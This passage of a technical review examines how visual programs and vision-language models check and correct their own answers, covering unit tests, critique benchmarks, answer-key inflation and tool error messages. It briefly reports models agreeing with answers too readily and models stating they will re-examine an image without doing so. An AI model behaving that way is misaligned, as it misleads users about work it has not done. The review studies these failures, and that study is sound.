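The simplest use of the score is to write several programs and keep the one that passes the most tests. Panagopoulou and colleagues tried this on GQA and two benchmarks, Winoground and SugarCREPE, in which the program judges whether a caption matches an image. With five programs and five tests, mean accuracy rose by 11.4 points over a single program. Both 7B code models also beat GPT-4o-mini, by 7.7 points on average, although GPT-4o-mini wrote only one program and had no tests.

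Most of this gain came from avoiding crashes. The main results count every crash as a wrong answer, but the supplement gives results where a crashed program falls back to direct answering. The table shows mean accuracy over the three benchmarks under both rules.

| Method | CodeLlama-7B, crash counts as wrong | CodeLlama-7B, with fallback | CodeGemma-7B, crash counts as wrong | CodeGemma-7B, with fallback |
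|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 35.1 | 48.3 | 41.3 | 47.4 |
| Most common answer of five | 43.3 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 48.3 |
| Best of five by tests | 48.7 | 48.7 | 50.6 | 50.6 |

With the fallback, the gain from tests shrinks from 13.6 to 0.4 points for CodeLlama and from 9.3 to 3.2 points for CodeGemma. For CodeLlama, a majority vote does slightly better than the tests and needs no generated images.

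The two matching benchmarks also make the gain look more impressive than it is. Half of Winoground's pairings match, so guessing would score 50%. The selected programs scored 49.7% and 51.9%, and their scores on SugarCREPE were similarly close to chance. GQA is more informative, and selection by tests with the fallback raised accuracy on it from 44.8% to 49.3% for CodeLlama and from 44.8% to 48.1% for CodeGemma. Majority voting reached 49.1% and 46.6%, respectively.

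A second round of grading gives better evidence that the tests improve logic. Among programs that answered GQA questions correctly, graders rated 86% of those selected by tests as fully correct, compared with 77% of the ordinary ones. The paper's claim that tests reduce right answers from wrong programs by 40% comes from this comparison. With about 100 programs in each group, the nine-point difference could be due to chance, but the share graded plainly incorrect also fell, from 14% to 5%. Panagopoulou and colleagues did not grade programs chosen by majority vote, so some of the improvement may come from choosing among five programs rather than from the tests.

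### Declining to answer

The system can also reject a program that scores too low. In a test of this approach, ViUniT wrote one program per question and had BLIP-2 answer directly if the program scored below 0.7. On GQA, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 54.2% for CodeLlama and 54.6% for CodeGemma. The comparison system already switched to BLIP-2 after a crash, so avoiding crashes cannot explain this gain. On the matching benchmarks, where the fallback was an image-text matching model, CodeLlama's results fell slightly and CodeGemma's rose.

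The GQA gain is the largest the tests produced when crashes are treated fairly. However, the comparison does not include BLIP-2 answering every question directly. If BLIP-2 is better than the programs overall, rejecting programs at random would also help.

The tests rejected some programs that had given the right answer. Panagopoulou and colleagues inspected 40 of these and judged 65% to be unreliable anyway. The rest, roughly a third, were false alarms.

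The project page, *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, says that as few as 2% of programs that pass the tests give wrong answers. But the paper calculates this rate as a share of all programs, including those that fail the tests, so the error rate among passing programs can be much higher. If only 10% of programs passed a strict threshold, for example, a rate of 2% would mean that one in five passing programs was wrong.

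### Prompting again, or choosing the best of several

The third use is to return the failed tests to the code model. If a program scores below 0.7, the model receives the program's code and answers, the captions and the expected answers, and writes a new version. Unlike VDebugger's critic, the model has an expected answer to compare with the actual one.

Averaged over the three benchmarks and both models, one round of rewriting programs with low test scores beat prompting with error messages by 7.5 points. But an error message can trigger a rewrite only after a crash, while a low test score can trigger one for a program that runs. The gain therefore reflects both better feedback and more second attempts.

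Choosing the better of two independently written programs is a closer comparison for self-correction, because it also allows a second attempt but does not show the model its failure. The table gives accuracy on GQA, counting crashes as wrong.

| Method | Programs written | CodeLlama-7B | CodeGemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 1 | 36.0 | 41.8 |
| Prompt again with error message | up to 2 | 37.9 | 42.6 |
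| Prompt again with failed tests | up to 2 | 46.7 | 45.8 |
| Best of two by tests | 2 | 41.9 | 44.0 |
| Best of three by tests | 3 | 45.7 | 46.1 |
| Best of five by tests | 5 | 49.3 | 48.0 |

One rewrite based on failed tests did about as well as choosing from three programs. It clearly beat choosing from two for CodeLlama, but CodeGemma's 1.8-point advantage could be noise. Choosing from five programs did better than either kind of re-prompting. A second round of rewriting raised CodeLlama's score on GQA by only 0.3 points and lowered CodeGemma's by 1.3.

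Even for CodeLlama, the content of the failed tests may not explain the whole gain. The repair prompt also contains new worked examples, and two of the four for GQA fix a crash caused by misusing a function. As with the robot advice in Aphale and Singh's experiment, some of this information could have been in the original prompt.

### Test scores as a training reward

Training a model to write better visual programs requires a way to score them. *Self Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis* (2024) notes that a fine-grained reward is hard to build because there is no dataset of human preferences between visual programs. The usual substitute gives a program 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise, but this requires labelled data and rewards incorrect programs that reach the right answer by chance.

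ViUniT instead gives a program full reward if it scores at least 0.8 on its tests, and otherwise a reward equal to its score. Trained this way, CodeLlama reached a mean accuracy of 43.0% and CodeGemma 47.2%, compared with 42.5% and 45.1% for the reward based on right answers. Scores varied by several points between runs, so it is safer to treat the two rewards as equally good. ViUniT's reward is still useful because it needs no labels. Programs also crashed less often, with CodeGemma's crash rate falling from 11.7% to 4.7%.

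### When the test itself is wrong

Three annotators checked 300 of ViUniT's tests and found that the expected answer matched the image in only 75% of them, and in 68% of those for GQA. The most common fault was an object missing from the image. The language model can also write a wrong answer for a valid caption, and one of the hand-written examples it learns from contains this error. For the question of whether an airplane is flying in the sky with birds below it, the caption describes the airplane floating in the sea with birds above, but the expected answer is "yes".

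Faulty tests cause many false alarms when the system uses a fixed threshold. With five tests, a program has to pass four to score at least 0.7. Assume that a program is entirely correct, that its vision tools make no mistakes, and that each GQA test is independently valid with probability 0.68. The chance of passing is then

$$0.68^5 + 5 \times 0.68^4 \times 0.32 \approx 0.49$$

so the system would reject a perfect program about half the time. This costs little if direct answering is a good substitute. It is worse when the model has to rewrite the program, because the feedback then blames correct code for a missing object in the picture. Choosing among programs tolerates faulty tests better, since a correct program only has to score higher than the others.

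Panagopoulou and colleagues also tried an image-generation method in which a language model first decides where each object should go, and this helped most on questions about position. Another option is to check the images before using them. *VisionFoundry* (2026), a system that generates training images for vision-language models, turns each question and answer into a statement and asks a judge model whether the image matches it. If not, the system can edit the image and try again. However, the judge is told to ignore minor details, so it could overlook a small object that decides the answer.

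The annotators did not check whether the vision tools could read the generated images, and one example in the supplement suggests that this matters. To decide whether a picture contains any plastic tables, one candidate program searches for "plastic table" and answers "yes" if the detector finds one. The logic is sound, but the program answered "yes" on all five test images, including two where the correct answer was "no", probably because the detector accepted tables of any material. ViUniT chose another program that uses a separate tool to check the material, and that program passed every test.

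Rejecting the first program was useful here, because the detector would probably make the same mistake on a real photograph. But a test score measures the program and its tools together, so a low score could come from either. The tools may also behave differently on clean generated images than on cluttered photographs, in which case the wrong program could score higher.

Testing also takes a lot of computation. Choosing among five programs takes five generated images and 25 test runs, each of which may call several vision models, before the system answers. Training with the test reward took 90 minutes per round, compared with 30 for the reward based on correct answers. Tests depend on the question, not the photograph, so a system could reuse them when a question is repeated. Reuse would save little on ViUniT's GQA test set, which had 474 different questions among 502 examples.

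### Checks during the run and checks by reading

The 33% figure comes from an old 7B code model. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, the programs GPT-4o wrote for ViperGPT were logically correct on all the tasks tested. As the programs' logic improves, a larger share of the remaining silent errors will come from the vision tools. Tests on other images cannot show whether a tool has made an error on the user's photograph.

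*VIRO* (2026) addresses this for the task of finding the object a phrase describes. A validator checks each program before it runs and sends the language model feedback suited to the type of mistake. During the run, each operation checks its own result against the image and discards doubtful detections before later steps use them. To make this possible, VIRO limits programs to a fixed set of operations instead of free-form Python. Checking each operation would not expose the fault in the blue-ball program, because that program never makes the comparison it needs.

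A language model can look for such missing steps by reading the plan and code. In *No Labels, No Problem* (2025), a verifier checks whether a plan's steps are consistent and answer the question, and a separate prompt is used to check whether the code matches the plan. The scores serve as a training reward, again without labelled answers. The verifier is instructed to assume that every step will execute correctly but to require a plan for handling failed detections. This method avoids generating images, but it depends on the verifier detecting the fault in the text.

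VisualCoding has labelled images, so it needs no generated tests. Its programs also return diagnostics with each result, and the system checks that an answer is valid before using it.

The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) recommends evaluating visual programs by combining answer accuracy with other checks, including replaying the operations, removing the evidence and testing on counterfactual images. A counterfactual image is one in which a detail has been changed that should change the answer, such as moving the blue ball out of the box. Editing the original photograph this way would keep the clutter and lighting that ViUniT's generated scenes may lack, but someone would still have to confirm that the edit worked.

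## Asking a model to find and correct its own visual mistakes

VDebugger's critic had an execution trace, and ViUniT had test images with expected answers. A model that answers directly has neither, so it can check its answer only against the image and its own reasoning. *VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tests how well vision-language models do this. It scores critique (finding the mistakes in an answer) separately from correction (using a critique to produce a better answer). The best models corrected most wrong answers when people wrote the critiques, but far fewer when the models wrote their own.

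### Labels for every step

VISCO contains 1,645 answers to questions from 18 existing datasets. Some questions, such as geometry problems, need reasoning, while others mainly need perception, such as counting giraffes or reading a sign. Seven models, including GPT-4o, wrote the answers, each with up to five sentences of reasoning. Wu and colleagues treated each sentence as a step, and three annotators labelled the steps right or wrong and explained the errors. Of the answers, 502 were wrong, 179 were right but contained a faulty step, and 964 had no errors.

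A critic has to judge the final answer, judge each step and explain each fault. Each of these tasks gets an F1 score for identifying mistakes. The critique score is the geometric mean of the three scores:

$$\text{VISCore} = (F1_{\text{answer}} \times F1_{\text{step}} \times F1_{\text{explanation}})^{1/3}$$

A model that guesses the labels well but can't explain them gets a low combined score. GPT-4o scored 63.0 for answers, 57.2 for steps and 39.8 for explanations, for a combined score of 52.4.

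Correction gain is the percentage of wrong answers that the model fixes minus the percentage of right answers that it breaks, or $hr - ab$ in the first section's notation. It weights both percentages equally, but VISCO has more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones, so accuracy can fall even when the gain is positive. At a gain of 5 points, accuracy falls if the model breaks more than about 4% of the right answers.

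### Human critiques and the models' own

The table shows results for some of the models. The last two columns give the correction gain when people write the critiques and when the model writes its own.

| Model | Critique score | Gain, human critique | Gain, own critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.3 | 73.7 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 | 78.0 | 24.9 |
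| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 42.6 | 58.9 | 15.4 |
| InternVL2-76B | 26.4 | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 37.4 | 31.5 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-OV-72B | 35.3 | 33.4 | −10.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 11.4 | 34.8 | −11.7 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro must have fixed at least 78% of the wrong answers when given human critiques. Nine of the 23 models tested on correction had a negative gain when they used their own critiques. Most models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did worse than random guessing at judging answers and steps.

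Wu and colleagues conclude that critique is the bottleneck. That fits the strongest models, but for some models correction is a bottleneck too. LLaVA-OV-72B was a better critic than InternVL2-76B but gained less than half as much from human critiques.

Besides describing the mistake, the human critiques included a verdict on the final answer. If a model is asked whether a picture contains a knife and is told that its "no" is wrong, it can infer the right answer without looking at the picture. The verdict also kept the model from needlessly changing right answers. The human column is therefore best read as an upper limit.

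The figures for the models' own critiques also need careful interpretation, because the seven models' answers were fixed in advance and most critics were judging another model's work. GPT-4o could have improved on a 7B model's answer simply by solving the question itself. The leaderboard doesn't test models revising an answer without a critique or answering afresh, so it can't separate the value of the critique from that of another attempt by a stronger model.

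### Three ways critics go wrong

The critics' most important failure on visual tasks is missing errors of perception. In one example, the critic accepted a reasoning step that misread digits in the picture. GPT-4o's critique score was 46.8 on perception tasks and 55.7 on reasoning tasks, while human experts did slightly better on perception than on reasoning. In a sample that Wu and colleagues checked by hand, faulty perception was also the sole cause of 38% of the critics' errors on reasoning tasks and a partial cause of another 22%.

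Models also judged too few answers wrong. LLaVA-v1.6-34B marked only 5.7% of the benchmark's answers as incorrect, although 30.5% were. Wu and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may have taught them to agree with users.

When a critic did find an error, it tended to treat later steps as wrong too. In one case, a critic rejected step 5 because of a mistake in step 4, even though step 5 depended only on step 3. Wu and colleagues tested this by inserting an error into the middle of otherwise correct reasoning. The critics then rejected many more of the correct steps, especially those after the error.

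### Going back to the image

Wu and colleagues' remedy, LookBack, makes the critic model check individual statements before it judges a step. Suppose a step states that the toilet is directly behind the cat and that the cat is not turning away from it. The model turns these claims into two questions and answers each from the image. If it finds that the toilet is behind the cat but the cat is turning away, it marks the step as wrong.

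| Model | Critique score | With LookBack | Gain, own critique | With LookBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 23.3 | 30.7 | 5.5 | 11.7 |
| InternVL2-26B | 25.2 | 38.7 | 6.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 | 55.5 | 24.9 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o | 52.2 | 57.7 | 28.8 | 34.9 |

Critique improved by an average of 13.4 points on perception tasks and 7.1 on reasoning tasks. The larger gain on perception tasks suggests that checking statements against the image helps. But LookBack also adds the original question to the list, so some of the gain may come from the model answering it again and comparing the two answers.

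Splitting up the reasoning can introduce new mistakes. In one example with four images, a reasoning step discussed a blue car in the first image. The question extracted from that step referred only to "the blue car", without specifying the image, and the critique went wrong.

### How an answer key inflates the results

The same problem had already appeared in text-only models. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined earlier studies in which language models seemed to improve their own reasoning. In some of these, the experimenters checked each answer against the correct one and stopped once the model was right. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without this answer key, using up to two rounds of correction. The table gives percentage accuracy on grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) and multiple-choice common-sense questions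 (CommonSenseQA).

| Model and test | First answer | With answer key | Without, round 1 | Without, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

With the key, the model never revises a right answer, so $a = 0$ in the break-even formula, and every wrong answer gets another try, so $h = 1$. Accuracy after one round becomes

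$$p' = p + (1-p)\,r$$

which can't be lower than $p$, however poor the model is at judging its own work. Random guessing shows how little this proves. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a system that guessed among the untried ones would fix a quarter of the original errors in each round. Starting from 75.8%, it would reach 87.9% after two rounds, only 1.8 points below GPT-3.5's result with the key.

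GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy without the answer key overstates the harm of self-correction, because the prompt told it to find problems with its answer and the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look plausible. With three other prompts, GPT-4-Turbo lost between 0.5 and 3 points after two rounds of self-correction on samples of 200 questions. Each loss is small enough to be chance, though accuracy fell in all six comparisons.

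Huang and colleagues found that studies can also overstate the benefit of self-correction by starting with a weak prompt or by comparing it with a method that gets fewer attempts. An earlier study asked a model to write text using a list of concepts without clearly stating that it had to use all of them, then credited self-correction with adding the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. On arithmetic questions, a debate between several copies of a model reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, but taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

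Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the wider literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no major study in which a language model improved its answers on general tasks when prompted to criticise them under fair conditions. They concluded that the main difficulty is producing reliable feedback, and Wu and colleagues later concluded the same for images.

### The same mistake with boxes

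Using answer keys still inflates results in newer visual work. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B to draw a box around the object a phrase describes, look at the box drawn on the picture, and revise it twice. They first trained it on examples of corrections, then added reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate final boxes. The table shows the percentage of chosen boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 under different rules for choosing among each question's three boxes.

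| Box chosen | Trained on examples | Plus reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| The last | 64.0 | 73.9 |
| The one where the box stops moving much | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| The one the model is most confident in | 72.3 | 76.2 |
| The one closest to the correct box | 82.0 | 82.0 |

Only the last rule beats the first box, and using it requires already having the correct box. An earlier version of Tripathy and Krishnan's paper reported the 82.0% as evidence that the method worked. Without training for revision, accuracy fell from 79.6% to 17.0% by the last box.

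The model's confidence in a box correlated only weakly with the box's quality, at about 0.22. A further test suggests that the model made little use of the box drawn on the returned image, even when that box was correct. Tripathy and Krishnan secretly replaced the model's first box with the correct one before the model revised it. For the model trained on examples, the revised box had an average IoU of 0.64, compared with 0.63 when it was shown its own box. Both were below the 0.72 of its first attempt. The experiment covers one small model and a single task, with 2,400 training examples.

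### When checking is easier than solving

The strongest reply to Huang and colleagues is that some answers are much easier to check than to produce. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of combining four numbers to make 24, where finding the combination takes search but checking it takes one line of arithmetic. Similarly, if a model lists several politicians born in New York, it can check each birthplace separately. LookBack applies this idea to images by replacing a judgement about a whole argument with several short questions, but the model must still see the image correctly to answer them.

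Changing the format can also make checking easier. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) tested models on ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from coloured grids. The model applied the rule in text and then checked the resulting grid as a picture, where a break in the pattern is easier to notice. This gave consistent gains, while checking in text often failed or made results worse. The gains may not carry over to photographs, which are much less clean than pictures drawn from a grid.

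Kamoi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also teach models to correct themselves, but many of the methods needed more than 100,000 examples of feedback. They point to reinforcement learning as well, and to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to recognise and fix mistakes as it reasons. VISCO provides some evidence that training can help with images. LLaVA-Critic-72B, a version of LLaVA-OV-72B trained to evaluate answers, had a correction gain of 15.4, compared with −10.2 for the original model. The same training did not help the 7B version, whose gain fell from −9.1 to −11.4.

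### Models that reason at length

Newer vision-language models often write long reasoning before they answer, with remarks such as "let me check the figure again". In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that make such remarks actually re-examine the image. They let a model reason about one image, then replaced it with a similar image that had a different answer. They added a sentence in which the model announced that it would look again, and let it continue. A model that looked again should have noticed that its earlier reasoning no longer fitted the image.

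The models usually carried on as before. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, a version trained to reason at length, answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw only the new image, but 34.1% after the swap. Thinking versions did worse than ordinary ones. Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 points in its Thinking version and 17.9 in its ordinary one. When a separate message from the user asked for the check instead, the 235B model recovered to 85.4%, so it could still read the new image despite the long text before it.

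The test shows that when a model writes that it will look again, this is poor evidence that it has checked anything. It doesn't show how often models miss ordinary mistakes, because images don't normally change halfway through a question.

Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, used the same image pairs to test which part of the earlier reasoning held the models back, and found that the models were mostly reusing their earlier observations. The study covered 16 models, each tested only on questions it could answer correctly from the new image alone. Deleting the sentences that described the old image and drew conclusions from it raised the rate of correct answers by 43.8 points more than deleting the same amount of other text. Deleting the old final answer barely changed which answer the models preferred.

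The same could happen in a tool chain, where an early misreading, like the wooden table in the first section, stays in the history. Fan and colleagues stopped the model from accessing its earlier reasoning while it worked out a new answer. Across five Qwen models, correct answers rose from 35.3% to 53.6%, and repeats of the old answer fell from 39.2% to 3.7%. Changing only the prompt brought no reliable gain. Hiding the earlier reasoning resembles resampling, and its benefit is consistent with the anchoring that Verma found in code. But over 40% of the answers then matched neither image, so the models did not regain their normal accuracy.

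Whether a model corrects a mistaken statement also seems to depend on where the statement appears in the conversation. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that text-only agents were more likely to reject a false claim when the same words came from an outside source instead of their own reasoning. Telling the agent to distrust itself did not have this effect. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a related result by Tsui. On average, 14 models without extended reasoning failed to correct their own errors in 64.5% of cases where they could correct the same errors from someone else. VISCO presented each answer to the critic as material to evaluate, so its scores may overstate how well models catch their own mistakes mid-reasoning.

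Other tests of vision-language models point the same way:

- *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that models reconsidered what they had seen less and less as their reasoning went on, while reconsideration of the argument peaked midway.
- *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes models that did reverse a planted error, but often from general knowledge. One rejected the claim that a kite was lower than a volleyball because kites usually fly high.
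- *Aha Moment Revisited* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning gained more from a majority vote over several answers than from choosing among them by self-verification.
- *Reflect-R1* (2026) found that video models generally lost accuracy when they reconsidered an answer without new evidence. Its remedy is to have the model fetch further evidence with tools.

New evidence helps only if the model fetches it, and agents often fail to inspect even their finished work (see the discussion of many tools and changing requests).

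Ordinary reinforcement learning may not teach self-correction by itself. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) explains that models rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one during training, so there are few successful corrections to reward. Artificial examples can supply the missing corrections but may also teach unwanted behavior. When Tripathy and Krishnan used randomly shifted boxes as the mistakes to correct, their model learned to draw a bad first box.

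*Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by training the model to imitate the correction but not the steps that may have led to the error. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to tie the corrections to the image. The trained models did better on unfamiliar data than models trained without reflection, or with reflection only weakly tied to the image. This is the best recent evidence that vision-language models can learn to correct themselves, but it conflicts with Tripathy and Krishnan's result on boxes. The difference may come from the training method, the amount of data or the task.

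It is less clear how the strongest commercial models would do. Shi and colleagues could test only open models, because the experiment requires swapping the image and inserting a sentence while the model is still reasoning.

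## Rewriting error messages for an agent that measures distances

When a tool rejects a call, the program that runs the tool can often identify exactly what was missing, and the developer decides how much of this to include in the error message. Grange and Glantz (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, rewrote the error messages of a small set of measuring tools, and the number of failed calls fell by about three quarters. But in some runs the model never called a tool, so it never received an error message.

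### Tools that have to run in order

The model is Qwen3.5-4B, a small open vision-language model that Grange and Glantz did not train further. It answers questions from ReVSI-Bench, a benchmark built on videos of indoor rooms. The questions ask how far apart two objects are, how long an object is, which of several objects is closest to or farthest from another, and in which direction something lies for a person standing by one object and facing another. The model has five tools:

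- `detect_object_3d` returns a 3D box around a named object, positioned relative to the camera.
- `project_box_to_world` converts that box to coordinates shared by the whole room.
- `calculate_object_size` returns the longest side of a box.
- `calculate_object_distance` returns the gap between two boxes.
- `relative_direction` returns an answer such as "left" or "back".

The order matters because the detector measures each object from the video frame that shows it best, and the camera may have moved between frames. Boxes from two different frames can't be compared until both are in room coordinates. A distance question takes five calls: detect and convert the first object, detect and convert the second, then measure. A size question takes two, because an object's length is the same in any coordinates. A direction question involves three objects and takes seven calls, and choosing among four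 candidates takes 14.

The model passes only object names, such as "sofa", and the surrounding program stores the coordinates and does the arithmetic. For two boxes with centres $\mathbf{c}_a$ and $\mathbf{c}_b$, the distance is

$$d = \max(0,\ \lVert \mathbf{c}_b - \mathbf{c}_a \rVert - r_a - r_b)$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are how far each box extends from its centre towards the other. In one example, the centres of a television and a wall picture were 3.34 metres apart and the tool returned 3.05 metres. The correct answer was 3.20.

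Mean relative accuracy (MRA) scores distance and size answers by the share of ten error tolerances, from 5% to 50%, that each answer meets. An answer that is 12% off scores 0.8, and one more than 50% off scores 0.

In the main experiment, the prompt contained a fixed recipe, the exact sequence of tool calls for the question's type. The table compares the model's scores without tools, with the best real detector, and with reference boxes from the dataset's annotations. The last column gives the score when a script instead of the model calls the tools in the right order.

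| Task | No tools | Best detector | Reference boxes | Reference boxes, script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (MRA) | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Size (MRA) | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Closest or farthest (%) | 39.1 | 67.4 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| Direction (%) | 25.9 | 73.4 | 80.0 | 100.0 |

The last two columns show that the model lost little by calling the tools itself, except on direction. On the other three tasks, most of the remaining loss came from the detector. Detector errors affected size most because it depends directly on the length of the box, which the best detector typically got wrong by about 14%.

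With weaker detectors, the system did worse than it did with no tools. Its distance score fell to 0.26 MRA with a detector called OVMono3D, although the detector returned a box for every object. The detector's mistakes did not raise errors, so no error message could have helped.

### Three versions of the feedback

Grange and Glantz then removed the recipe. They wrote a new, generic prompt in which they described the tools and told the model to work out which ones to call and in what order, and to compute the answer instead of guessing. They used reference boxes to develop the feedback on 80 questions, half about distance and half about size.

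At first, a model that asked for a distance too early received a message like "No 3D box found for [tv, sink]". The message gave no hint about what to do next, and could easily be read as meaning that the detector had failed to find the objects. The model tended to repeat the same call, and averaged 5.0 calls per question when 3.5 would have been enough.

The rewritten message stated what was missing, as in "No world-space box for [tv, radiator]", and then how to fix it: "For each of these objects call project_box_to_world first." In a third stage, Grange and Glantz also added one example of the correct order of calls for each of the four tasks.

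| Stage | Distance (MRA) | Size (MRA) | Tool errors | Runs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 0.575 | 0.883 | 138 | 5 of 80 |
| Rewritten messages | 0.878 | 0.723 | 36 | 14 of 80 |
| Rewritten messages and examples | 0.938 | 0.928 | 13 | 0 of 80 |

The distance score rose by 0.30, which makes sense because distance questions need the longer chain and had the most room for ordering mistakes. The size score fell by 0.16. (The paper's text gives the lower size score as 0.74, but 0.723 agrees with its overall average.) Grange and Glantz attribute the fall to the runs that skipped the tools, since the prompt still never showed the model when it needed a tool.

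The new messages probably did not cause more runs to skip the tools. A run with no tool call never receives a tool error, and Grange and Glantz used deterministic decoding, so the same prompt and question should produce the same first reply in both stages. Something else probably differed between the stages, so the new messages may not account for all of the gain in distance either, although a drop from 138 errors to 36 is large.

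### Examples that stopped helping

The next test covered all four tasks with 40 questions each, again using reference boxes and the rewritten messages. The fixed-recipe scores come from the full question sets.

| Prompt | Distance (MRA) | Size (MRA) | Closest or farthest (%) | Direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.94 | 0.97 | 92.5 | 70.0 |
| Generic and examples | 0.89 | 1.00 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
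| Fixed recipe | 0.94 | 0.97 | 92.1 | 80.0 |

The generic prompt matched the recipe on three tasks. With clear error messages, the model could work out the order of calls itself, including in the 14-call chains. The examples now lowered two scores and raised two, although they had seemed decisive on 80 questions.

A developer who had tested only distance and size in the first experiment would have kept the examples. But testing too few tasks only partly explains this, because the benefit disappeared even on those two. With examples, their average score rose from 0.80 to 0.93 in the first experiment but fell from 0.955 to 0.945 in the second. By then the generic prompt was much better. It led to the correct final tool on 98% of size questions and all distance questions, so at most one of those 80 runs can have skipped the tools, compared with 14 of 80 before. Grange and Glantz warn that the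 experiments used different questions and mixes of tasks, but the gap seems too large for the choice of questions alone to explain. The examples probably looked good at first because they stopped the agent from skipping the tools, a fault that had almost disappeared by the second experiment.

The harm from examples is also uncertain. The drop from 92.5% to 80.0% is five questions out of 40, and the gain on direction is two questions. Grange and Glantz suggest that an example can push the model towards the example's chain when a question needs a different one. The cause may be more specific, though they did not test this. One example shows how to find the object closest to a lamp and ends by telling the model to pick the smallest distance, but some questions in this task ask for the farthest object.

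Other evidence suggests that the value of examples depends on the task. Some of what ViperGPT's examples taught applied only to RefCOCO. *Meta-Tool* (2026) gave small language models zero to five examples along with the tools' documentation. Scores rose on most of its four benchmarks but stayed roughly flat on one that required shell commands, which the models probably knew from their original training.

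Edits to the prompt can be just as uneven. *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives vision-language models nine tools for perception, search and computation. The researchers had a coding agent revise the system's instructions, tool descriptions and output templates for four datasets, using Qwen3-VL-8B. The revisions raised scores by 4.1 and 3.7 points on two datasets where a review of failures had recommended changes to the text. On the other two, where the review had mostly recommended new tools, the revised text lowered scores by 0.5 and 1.0 points, while new tools raised them by 8.2 and 4.5.

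The reference boxes are the main limit on what the recipe-free tests can show. Every correctly ordered call returned accurate geometry, so ordering mistakes were almost the only ones the tools could report. These are unusually easy to explain, because the program only has to check whether it has stored the box it needs. No such check exists when a detector draws a box around the wrong object. Grange and Glantz also used the reference boxes to choose the video frames, even in the runs with real detectors. All the results come from one small model and one collection of indoor scenes.

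### What the wording changes

The rewritten messages described the cause more accurately than the originals and also named the next call. Grange and Glantz did not test these changes separately, but Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, did so with text-only agents. They stopped tasks at a chosen tool call, made that call fail, and let five OpenAI models continue from the same point with different messages. The table gives the average percentage of tasks recovered for four of their seven kinds of failure. The impossible step in the last column was something the agent could not do, such as running a terminal command.

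| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause | Cause and the tool to call | Cause and an impossible step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing required field | 86 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| Expired login | 61 | 82 | 84 | 45 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| Rate limit | 59 | 5 | 88 | 8 |

Wording hardly mattered when a field was missing, because the models could find the fault in their own call, but it mattered a great deal when the fault lay elsewhere. When a permission was missing, the models recovered only if the message pointed to the repair, and naming the login tool worked better than a general request to re-authorise. When the models hit a rate limit, naming the cause worked worse than giving no details, because they took it as a reason to stop. Stopping would often be sensible in practice, but the simulated limit disappeared immediately, so the test rewarded trying again at once.

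A distance call made too early is most like Xu and Wu's expired-login error, because both require another call first. For that error, clearly stating the cause recovered almost as many tasks as naming the tool. Correcting the misleading message "No 3D box found" might therefore have removed much of the looping without any added instruction, although Xu and Wu's models are far more capable than Qwen3.5-4B.

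Bad advice can do more harm to a stronger model. When a login had expired, GPT-6 Astra recovered 75% of tasks if the error message gave only the cause, but 6% if it also included an instruction to run a terminal command. The model then usually left the repair to the user, even though it could have called the login tool. The added instruction lowered GPT-5.5's recovery rate by only 18 percentage points. Xu and Wu surveyed 150 widely used tool servers and found that 62 of the 67 instructions attached to credential errors were to run a command, change a configuration or visit a web page. These instructions are reasonable for a developer, but many agents cannot carry them out.

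Where the error message appears also matters. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open text models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The correct response to a temporary error was to repeat the call. In the first experiment, five of the six models did so in at most 37% of cases when the error appeared in the tool's reply, but nearly always when it appeared in a separate note presented as a user message. Adding one sentence of guidance to the tool's reply also helped most models.

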